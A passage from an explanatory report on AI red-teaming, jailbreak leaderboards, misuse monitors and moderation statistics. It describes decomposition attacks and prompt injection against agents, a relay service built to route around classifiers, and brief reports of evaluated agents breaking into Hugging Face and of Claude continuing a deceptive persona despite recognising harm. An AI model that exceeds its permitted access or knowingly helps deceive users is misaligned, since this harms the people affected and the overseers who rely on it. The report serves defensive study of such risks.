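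| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity alone cost $24. FAR.AI's cost figures assume that the attacker already has its software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted the attacks. The expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they included at least as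 many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

The paper's acknowledgements name no sponsor, but FAR.AI has tested models for various developers before and after release, according to its *Model Evaluation* page. Cunningham and colleagues also thank it for red-teaming versions of Anthropic's classifiers. These ties are unlikely to explain the gap, since every model faced the same attacks. But Anthropic may have already met some of FAR.AI's methods and fixed the weaknesses they exposed.

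Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would have helped anyone. Their automatic judges missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. In biology the judges missed about a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would typically have scored about 67%, below the 75% cut-off for counting as universal. The misses were probably less evenly spread than that, given the ten universal jailbreaks found for Grok 4.3, but the absence of biological ones for Grok 4.5 is still weaker evidence than it looks. FAR.AI accepts that it may have undercounted but argues that the ranking would stay the same, which seems right for a gap this large.

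### Open-weight and closed models

In September 2026 Scale AI tested six models for cyber misuse with 1,849 human-written prompts, and it published the results in November (Oathout et al.). A language model counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

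Scale ran this test and sells such testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it benefits when buyers worry about untested models. Scale recommends testing long conversations and coding-agent sessions, but each prompt in this test was a single message. A closed model's score of under 1% therefore covers only its response to someone who asks once and doesn't try again.

Scale and FAR.AI both observe that an attacker refused by one model can go to another, but they draw different conclusions. Oathout and colleagues argue that a closed model protects nobody by refusing to explain a port scanner, a common tool for finding open connections on a network. The attacker will get the explanation from an open-weight model, and only the honest developer will lose out. FAR.AI argues that every developer should meet a common minimum standard for safeguards. Both can be right, because the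 argument for refusing less works for common knowledge but is much weaker for help that only a few models can give.

### What zero successes can prove

None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Universal jailbreaks could still exist among untested combinations, and simple statistics show how common they could be.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the outcome of one attempt does not affect the others. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this last probability falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

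Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%. On a service that receives a million such attempts, that would mean 1,000 successes. A tester would need three million failed attempts, with no successes, to lower the bound to one in a million. A company could accept a 0.1% rate for spam but not for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon.

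For FAR.AI's test the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The software could produce more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. A clean result on 1,000 of them is therefore compatible with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks in the set, though the real number may well be zero. The bound is only approximate, because Timm and colleagues spread their sample evenly over 23 basic strategies and their judges missed some successes.

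The bound also depends on what counts as an attempt. In Anthropic's first test, an attempt could be an hour, a message or a person. If each person counts as one attempt, none of the 183 succeeded, and the rule gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the true success rate. In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. At that rate, a group of 183 would find no universal jailbreak about 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, but it shows that the second result need not have been surprising after the first.

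### Why real attackers break the rule

The 3/*n* rule works when each draw is independent and the pool stays the same, as with balls drawn from an unchanging urn. It is not a good guide to misuse because future attackers will not pick their prompts at random from the tester's collection.

An attacker learns from each refusal and adjusts, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. In Anthropic's public demonstration, participants had no complete success in the first five days, then four in the next two. Attackers also share what works. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the success rate may rise from near zero before its discovery to near 100% for everyone who copies it, until the company blocks the jailbreak.

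A tester's attempts are often not independent. If a program writes 10,000 variations on one idea and the model has learned to resist that idea, all 10,000 will fail, and the tester will learn little more from them than from a handful.

FAR.AI's results depended heavily on who chose the attacks. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the combinations an expert chose from the same techniques. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. A confidence bound based on the random sample would have been correct for random attackers but far off for this expert. The expert was not even adapting to the models' replies, because Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive methods because of their cost.

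Others have tried such methods on one of the models that held. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, from different companies, agreed. The campaign drew 620 such answers from Claude Fable 5. This does not contradict FAR.AI's result, since single harmful answers on many subjects are much easier to get than a universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks. But it does show that holding against every attack in one set of tests is weak evidence about other attacks and other harms.

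AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although the model passed a different attacker's test for universal jailbreaks.

When attackers adapt, the time a skilled person needs to get past a safeguard is a better measure than a success rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that people who found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's old classifiers said they needed 27 hours on average, and that the only universal jailbreak found for the first redesigned version took 100 hours. The number of cases is tiny, but a company can compare hours of skilled work with the patience and resources of the attackers in its threat model.

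The effort needed to jailbreak a model also seems to reflect how much its developer invests in defence. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team has worked on jailbreaks with most of the leading developers, reports that the team broke every leading system it tested, although doing so has become much harder. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so companies cannot count on more capable models being safer.

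Providers can also adapt, for example by noticing a user who keeps trying and closing the account, but none of these tests allowed for that. The rate that testers measure on a fixed system may therefore be either too high or too low, and they cannot tell which from the test alone.

### What the tests leave out

These results cover only the harms that someone chose to test for. FAR.AI tested for weapons and cyberattacks, and Anthropic's reward programmes covered only weapons. The results don't show how even the best-performing models handle fraud, stalking or sexual deepfakes. An open-ended exercise can turn up other harms, but Feffer and colleagues found that people with limited time tended to go back to whatever was easy. In one exercise they reviewed, some testers kept attacking the same area because it reliably produced bad answers, so harder areas may have gone unexamined.

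A good result in one language or culture may also not hold in another. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, which gives industry advice, recommends testing in several languages. Testers also need to know local slurs and coded phrases, like the Bengali ones in ActiveFence's exercise, so translation alone is not enough.

The product that people use may differ from the one that testers attacked. Anthropic's version with the 44% refusal rate is the clearest example, but small differences matter too. One report from that test at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answer, but a programming error let the model send up to 128 more fragments of text afterward. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the error.

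New versions raise the same problem. In the automated campaign against Claude, testers got 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, though they used only two of their four families of methods on Fable 5.1. Raw counts depend partly on how many attempts each model faced, but these are a good reason not to assume that a later version keeps the protection of an earlier one. FAR.AI also tested the models only in conversation, whereas many people now use them as agents that run code and browse the web. Agents are harder to test safely, as OpenAI learned when its own agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

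A short testing schedule can make a weak system look strong. If Anthropic had ended its public demonstration after five days, it could have announced that hundreds of people had failed to break the system. The one high-risk flaw in the final 2026 system took 30 hours to find, which is most of a working week for one person. A company that gives its testers only a few days before a launch is likely to miss flaws that take longer to find.

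Outsiders face limits that a company's own team does not. They usually work through the public product and cannot see which safeguard stopped them, or compare the model with and without its safeguards. Companies' terms of use often forbid trying to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tests without permission can lose their account or face legal action. FAR.AI's comparison shows that outsiders can learn a lot through paid public access, but FAR.AI could not use internal evidence to explain why two of the models resisted its attacks.

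Finally, readers see only the tests that somebody chose to publish, and companies have reason to publish good results and withhold bad ones. Some secrecy about how a jailbreak works is justified, and FAR.AI made a reasonable compromise by publishing its counts after giving the affected companies a fuller version. It is much harder to excuse leaving out how many people tested, for how long, and how many attempts failed, because none of this would help an attacker. Feffer and colleagues found that organisers usually disclosed what tests by crowdworkers cost, but not what tests by experts cost.

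### Testing for child sexual abuse material

For most harms, a red team can ask the model for prohibited content and check whether the model produces it. But a tester who gets a model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may have committed a crime by creating an illegal image.

Testing is clearly needed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. A UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports this as a 26,385% increase in a year, which implies about 13 videos in 2024.

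In the US, the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not all of it, and it does not protect faked pornographic images of actual teenage girls, as Pfefferkorn (2024) explains in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a federal obscenity statute also covers computer-generated images that show no real child, if they are legally obscene. A tester cannot know beforehand whether the First Amendment will protect the model's next image.

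Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has therefore urged Congress to create a safe harbor, a rule that would protect companies from prosecution for responsible testing. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the proposal. Pfefferkorn repeated the call in early 2026, after the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, in an essay that Newser summarised. The essay compared AI testers with security researchers, whom the Justice Department agreed to protect only in 2022, after major Russian hacks. Congress does not appear to have acted since, so American developers still take a legal risk when they test.

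Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports a legal safe harbor for red-teaming but does not see the law as the main obstacle. It doubts that xAI, the developer of Grok, was much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbor would help companies that want to test their models, but it would not make other companies do so.

Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is illegal in the United Kingdom. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence of possessing or supplying an image generator adapted to produce it, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold such generators and test models. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), the minister responsible, explained that the testing defence would also cover extreme pornography and intimate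 images made without consent.

The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but its defence for testing protects only those whom ministers authorise through further regulations. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police, noted in July that only certain provisions had come into force at the end of June. A UK developer should therefore make sure it is authorised before it starts testing.

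A July 2026 press release on WebWire, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes a technique that checks whether a model could produce illegal material without asking it to produce any. If it works well, it would help sites that host open-weight models find the dangerous ones. But the technique only measures what a model can produce, and a company that offers an image tool also needs to know whether its safeguards would stop a user. Until the law allows testers to check this, a report that no tester got CSAM out of a model may only mean that no tester tried.

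### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues applied the phrase to AI red-teaming in 2024. They accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but objected to presenting it to the public as an answer to every risk when nobody had agreed what it involved.

The red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed differed in purpose, participants and what the organisers reported afterwards, and many did not target a specific threat. To address this, they proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer at each stage of a test. Before it starts, organisers should say which version of the model they will attack, which threat they are testing for, what would count as success and how much risk they would accept. Afterwards, they should report what they found,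 what the test cost and who is responsible for fixing the problems.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal to the charge that red-teaming is theater, but later tests partly address it. Sharma and colleagues and Timm and colleagues name the models they attacked, describe the attacker they have in mind, define success in numbers and report their graders' errors. Systems could also fail their tests, which is not true of theater. Two of the four models in FAR.AI's comparison did badly, and Anthropic reported that a stranger had broken its system within a week. Anthropic also redesigned its old classifiers after red-teamers found weaknesses in them. The rate of serious flaws in the first redesigned version was about half the earlier rate, although the new rate was based on only two flaws.

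These tests avoid the criticism because they are narrow. Each covers a few kinds of harm and a defined kind of attack, as Feffer and colleagues had asked, and none would support a general claim that a model is safe. The criticism still applies to a company that announces only that it has "extensively red-teamed" a product.

Someone should decide how much risk is acceptable before a test begins, but published reports mostly describe what happened and don't specify what result would have stopped a release. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard, but meeting it is voluntary. Anthropic published its findings about the jailbroken demonstration and kept improving the classifiers, but it did not say how many successful jailbreaks would have been too many.

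## How does moderation work once a tool is in use?

After release, a company has to find misuse of its tool among millions of ordinary conversations and decide how to respond to each case.

### From prompt to appeal

A user might ask a chatbot for an email telling a bank's customers that their accounts are locked, then for a copy of the bank's login page, and then for a script that forwards whatever visitors type into it. A security trainer might have a good reason to want the email and the page, but together with the script they make a phishing kit, used to trick people into handing over their passwords.

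To act on misuse, the company needs a rule against it in its usage policy. "No fraud" may be clear enough for users, but moderation programs and reviewers also need instructions for awkward cases, such as a fake login page for a training exercise.

Automated checks come next. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. In the phishing example, a classifier might pass the email and the page and flag only the script. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, the system may then block or change the answer, end the session or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

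Companies also take reports from users and outsiders. OpenAI aims to review these as quickly as possible, but *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), gives some reason for doubt. In September 2025, CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. They reported harmful answers to OpenAI and, by their count, got a response to one report in 20. The test was small and used a single account, so it can't show how OpenAI treats reports in general.

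One flagged message is weak evidence, so the company may look at the rest of the account. Someone who has copied one login page may well be a security trainer, but someone who has copied the pages of six banks in a week and asked how to get emails past spam filters probably isn't. OpenAI considers how severe a violation is, what the law requires and whether the user has broken the rules before.

A human may never review a given case. OpenAI says only that its team "may review" flagged content. According to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised Microsoft employees review flagged content from the Azure OpenAI service when the classifier is not confident enough or the context is complex. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a day, so programs almost certainly made most of those decisions with little or no human review.

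The mildest response is to refuse one request and let the user carry on. The company can also warn the user, stop them from sharing a particular item, or limit what they can do with the tool. OpenAI can hide or restrict a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that a user has built for others. For serious or repeated violations, the company can suspend or close the account, and in severe cases it can report the user to the police. The phishing user would probably lose the account, especially if their earlier activity also suggested phishing.

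OpenAI and Anthropic both let banned users appeal. OpenAI reverses its action if the appeal succeeds. It may or may not explain its reasons when it acts, and a user who doesn't know which conversation caused a ban will find it hard to argue against.

### Images of child abuse

Moderating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) takes fewer steps than moderating other content, because no context could make it acceptable. When a user uploads an image, a program reduces it to a short code called a perceptual hash and compares that code with the codes of images that people have already confirmed as illegal. The program can also match slightly altered copies, because they produce the same or a similar code.

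Matching against lists of known abuse images works well for old images. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only several hundred thousand images have historically circulated, over and over. But a newly made image has no match on any list, so OpenAI also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to catch unrecorded abuse images.

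OpenAI reports all the child sexual abuse material it finds, including uploads and text requests, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse, and immediately bans the account. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement. If OpenAI sees evidence of ongoing abuse, its staff investigate further and send a supplemental report for priority handling.

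### Monitors that read the conversation

A company can build a classifier most quickly by prompting an existing language model to judge whether a text is harmful. It can change the rules by rewriting the prompt, but it pays for an extra model run on everything it checks. A model trained specifically for the task takes longer to build, but it costs less to run and can check an answer as it appears. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can get around a prompted classifier by splitting up a request.

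*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how well monitors cope with this when the model works as an agent. The study assembled about 6,200 transcripts and ran 17 monitor configurations on them. In some transcripts, the user carries out a "decomposition attack", splitting a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, much like the phishing user above. In others, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it. The victim of this "prompt injection" is often the user.

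Earlier benchmarks mostly measured whether a monitor raised an alarm at all, but Pramod and colleagues also measured when it did. The "harm window" runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful to the step that carries out the overall goal. The monitor's first alarm is timely if it falls within this window, endpoints included. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects passwords, logs in and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the harm window runs from message 25 to message 68.

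The monitors could flag no more than 10% of the benign transcripts. Within that limit, four monitors built on the same open model, Gemma 4, caught these shares of the harmful ones:

| What the monitor judges | Split-up requests: caught at all | Split-up requests: caught in time | Injections: caught at all | Injections: caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
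| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | no usable setting | no usable setting |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotations that another step has picked out | 93% | 50% | nearly 100% | 90% |

The monitor that judged overall intent failed on injections because its false alarm rate never fell below 63%. The benign transcripts in that test also contain a malicious instruction, but the agent ignores it. A monitor can tell the two kinds of transcript apart by watching what the agent does, but one that reacts to alarming text will flag both.

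Almost all the badly timed alarms on split-up requests came too early, often at a preparatory step. An early alarm may interrupt innocent work if it stops the agent, but it is fine if it only puts the account in a queue for review. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms, but they could also help in a review, since a company deciding whether to trust an account would want to know that its owner had made a harmful request.

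These results probably overstate somewhat how well the monitors would perform in real use. One model wrote all of the agent's messages and simulated its tools, and nobody in the main test was trying to fool the monitors. Pramod and colleagues also picked the alarm thresholds that worked best on the test data. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the timely share for split-up requests fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The start of the harm window is also uncertain because language models placed it. Two of them labelled the same 40 transcripts and agreed on the exact message in only 67.5% of them.

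### Probes that read the model

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, as input. The model computes these anyway, so running a probe adds little computation. Anthropic's newer classifier system uses one as its first check. A new version of the model generally needs a newly trained probe.

Probes have usually been less accurate than language models that read the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that did better, which the developer Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. For each fragment of text, the probe compresses Beam's activations, updates a running memory of the conversation and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful the exchange is at that point.

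To train the probe, Alfano and colleagues combined transcripts from an automated red-teaming program with data from real use and from vendors. A language model split each transcript into chunks containing a single request, action or explanation, and labelled each one harmful or harmless, producing more than a million labelled chunks. Labelling the chunks separately let the probe learn that a harmful request can have a harmless answer, which a single label for the whole conversation would have obscured.

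Alfano and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of benign conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged 5.4% of the benign conversations, many of which were deliberately difficult, but it flagged about 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%).

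The probe lost its advantage on single requests with no surrounding conversation, where all three language models that Alfano and colleagues tried did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. The test on long conversations also favoured the probe because it had trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels. That process left out chunks that the labelling model could not clearly classify, so the test contained few of the borderline cases that human reviewers would find hardest.

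Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that another company's red-teaming agent had made on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts had succeeded, compared with 0.56% that would have succeeded without setting off an alarm if the probe had been in place. But for 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviours, the probe still missed at least one successful attack. The attacker had also never faced the probe, so it could not adapt to it.

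The probe takes little computing power, but it does slow the model. With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6% when it had its own graphics processor, in addition to the four running Beam. When it shared one of those four, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Looking across conversations and accounts

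Neither study covers a user who spreads the work over many sessions or accounts, as real attackers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who built malware through free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke a project into ordinary-looking web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions.

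Summaries of many conversations can reveal patterns of misuse. Anthropic says its tool Clio and a method that summarises summaries have helped it find accounts to ban. Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations without identifying details and to group similar ones, so analysts can look for suspicious groups without reading everyone's messages. This protects privacy mainly during the search, because banning someone requires tracing the pattern back to a particular account.

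Analysts also look for signs that different accounts are connected. In one case, Anthropic found that an account logged in through the same proxies (relay computers that hide a user's location) as a network of accounts it had already banned. In another, it used shared infrastructure to trace one group of accounts to a second group run by the same China-based surveillance contractor. Such evidence can mislead, however, because many unrelated people may use the same commercial VPN.

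For the most serious cases, companies employ threat-intelligence teams to work out what a user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that leads come from automated detection, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. After an investigation, the team bans the accounts, uses its findings to improve the safeguards and may share them with governments and other companies.

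A single blocked request can lead to an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated because the application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military institute.

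The investigators found a platform through which dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service could use AI models. It routed their traffic through the United States and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Its developers had also set it up to send another company's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. The classifier had worked on each message, but only the investigation revealed that the service was built to get around it.

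A filter that checks single messages could hardly catch some kinds of misuse, such as a network of fake dating apps. A Chinese studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to pose as people on them, though it advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 invented personas and at least 25,000 people who talked to them. The users, who were in the United States, bought coins in the apps to pay for more messages. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

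The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character anyway. The studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for the paid workers and to make profile pictures, so no AI provider could see the whole scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly observes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages. OpenAI had itself banned a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, partly with an automated chatbot.

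Sometimes a ban comes too late to stop the harm. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used the model to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account but acknowledges that this did not affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with local AI models.

These are Anthropic's accounts of its own investigations, and it chose them because they were notable or new. They are good evidence of what some people do with the tools, but they don't show how common these uses are.

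### What the published counts show

Companies' transparency pages are one possible source on how moderation works once a tool is in use. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), and those for late 2025 come from *Public Data* by No AI Lockout, a campaign site that quotes the company.

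| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. More misuse, better detection or more users could explain the rise. Anthropic may also be counting more kinds of violation. Its page for 2024 mentioned only breaches of the Usage Policy, while the current one also mentions the terms of service and the rule against using Claude from unsupported countries, which someone could break without doing anything harmful with the tool.

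The number of banned accounts also doesn't show how many people misuse a tool, because one operator can hold many accounts. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its customers' requests to Claude, and that Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and switched to a second pool. A few operations like these can add thousands of bans, and stricter enforcement may lead them to open more accounts.

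The appeal figures are just as hard to interpret. The share of successful appeals tripled, which could mean that the bans became less accurate or that Anthropic became more willing to admit mistakes. The owners of about 96% of banned accounts did not appeal, but people with throwaway accounts have no reason to, and innocent users may give up.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no totals for bans or appeals, but it lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives figures of 75,027 for the first half of 2025 and 947 for the first half of 2024.

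The number of reports OpenAI sent grew about 134-fold in two years, but the pieces of content in them grew about 39-fold, from 3,252 to 126,226. The two figures differ because a typical report covered several items in 2024 and now covers roughly one. OpenAI cautions that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes supplemental reports.

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 (84%) came from matches with known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to a child. Anthropic does not account for the other 254. Most of the reports were therefore about images that already existed. They show that people upload abuse images to a chatbot, but they are little evidence of how often anyone tries to make new ones with AI.

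OpenAI's total is about eight times Anthropic's, but the companies have different numbers of users and different products, and ChatGPT can generate images. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how dangerous ChatGPT is or how vigilant OpenAI is compared with Anthropic. Google is hard to add to the comparison. It disables malicious accounts on its Gemini models and publishes figures on its reports to NCMEC, but Ars Technica noted that those figures don't show what share of the reports involves AI.

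The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish moderation data in a standard format, but the figures can be misread. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. It also explains that the company files warnings under "suspension", so a reader who took that category literally would overestimate how many users OpenAI had suspended.

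The counts also provide little information about what the banned users were doing. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these accounts because it had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. Anthropic banned well over a million accounts in the same period.

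None of these figures shows what share of misuse a company catches, because nobody knows how much it misses. A company could estimate how much it misses by having reviewers check a random sample of conversations its systems had not flagged. For rare misuse, the sample would have to be very large, and reviewers would have to read many innocent people's messages.

### After an output leaves the tool

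The AI provider can't remove copies posted elsewhere, so the victim of a sexual deepfake, for example, has to notify each platform that hosts it. The platform's staff or programs check the picture against the platform's rules and the law, and remove it if it violates either. The law sets deadlines for removing some kinds of content.

The platform can then save a hash of the picture to block new uploads of it, and share the hash so that other platforms can do the same. Platforms already do this for terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Its database held over 2.3 million hashes for 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in early 2024, according to Kelley and colleagues.

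Generative AI weakens this method because it makes creating a new image as easy as copying an old one. In 2023, one viral meme led to more than a million reports to NCMEC in one day. NCMEC could handle them only because software grouped the copies. Kelley and colleagues describe a concern that AI could produce a similar number of images that are all different, which would be much harder to sort.

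Provenance metadata and invisible watermarks can both help a platform trace a picture's origin. Provenance metadata is a record in the file that names the tool used to make the picture, often with a digital signature that exposes tampering. Anyone with the right software can read it, but a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many sites remove it when users upload a file. An invisible watermark, such as SynthID, is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot or some editing, though heavy editing may still destroy it. Detecting the watermark requires special software.

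Either mark usually identifies the tool but not the person who used it. The platform or the police would have to ask the provider who that was, and the provider could look for the picture in any records it had kept. A picture without a mark may still be AI-generated, because someone may have removed the mark or used an open-weight model that never added one.

Ordinary text copied into a post has no metadata, but a provider can still recognise words its own tool wrote. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces comments and cartoons from two groups of ChatGPT accounts to posts on X. Users in one group wrote prompts in Chinese, asking for comments that would let them pose as Americans and complain that data centres were raising electricity bills. They also had ChatGPT edit work reports on how to keep fake social media accounts alive.

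X could see the posts and how the accounts behaved, but not the prompts or the work reports. OpenAI had the prompts and reports, but could only ban the ChatGPT accounts. X had independently suspended some of the accounts linked to the second group. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had attracted little or no attention. In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave Apple and Google the names under which the studio had published its apps, since only Apple and Google could remove the apps from their stores.

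## What does moderation miss, and what does it cost?

Serious misuse is a tiny share of what people do with a popular AI tool, so even with a very accurate classifier, most of the people flagged will be innocent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is how common something is before anyone tests for it.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are serious misuse. A classifier that catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would flag 950 of the misuse conversations and about 100,000 others. Only 950 of the roughly 101,000 flags, or 0.94%, would be correct.

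The share of alarms that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of misuse that the classifier catches, and *f* is its false-positive rate. Here *b* is 0.00001, so *f* matters far more than *s*. Catching every case of misuse would raise the share of correct alarms only to 0.99%. To make half the alarms correct, the company would have to cut false alarms to about one in 105,000 innocent conversations, roughly a hundredth of the assumed rate.

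Tests can hide this problem because misuse makes up a large share of their examples. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a popular measure of accuracy, because its value depends on how many harmful examples the test contains. Their 10% limit on false alarms was reasonable for comparing monitors, but it would allow ten million false alarms a day on the imaginary chatbot.

Companies therefore review alarms before acting on them. Suppose a slower, more expensive model rereads every flagged conversation and keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. Trained staff then read what remains and confirm 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms.

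| After this stage | Real misuse still flagged | Innocent conversations still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.94% |
| Second model | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |
| Human reviewers | about 770 | about 50 | 94% |

The final list is far more reliable, but each stage has thrown out real cases. The company now misses about 230 a day instead of 50. It still wrongly accuses about 50 people a day, or about 18,000 a year.

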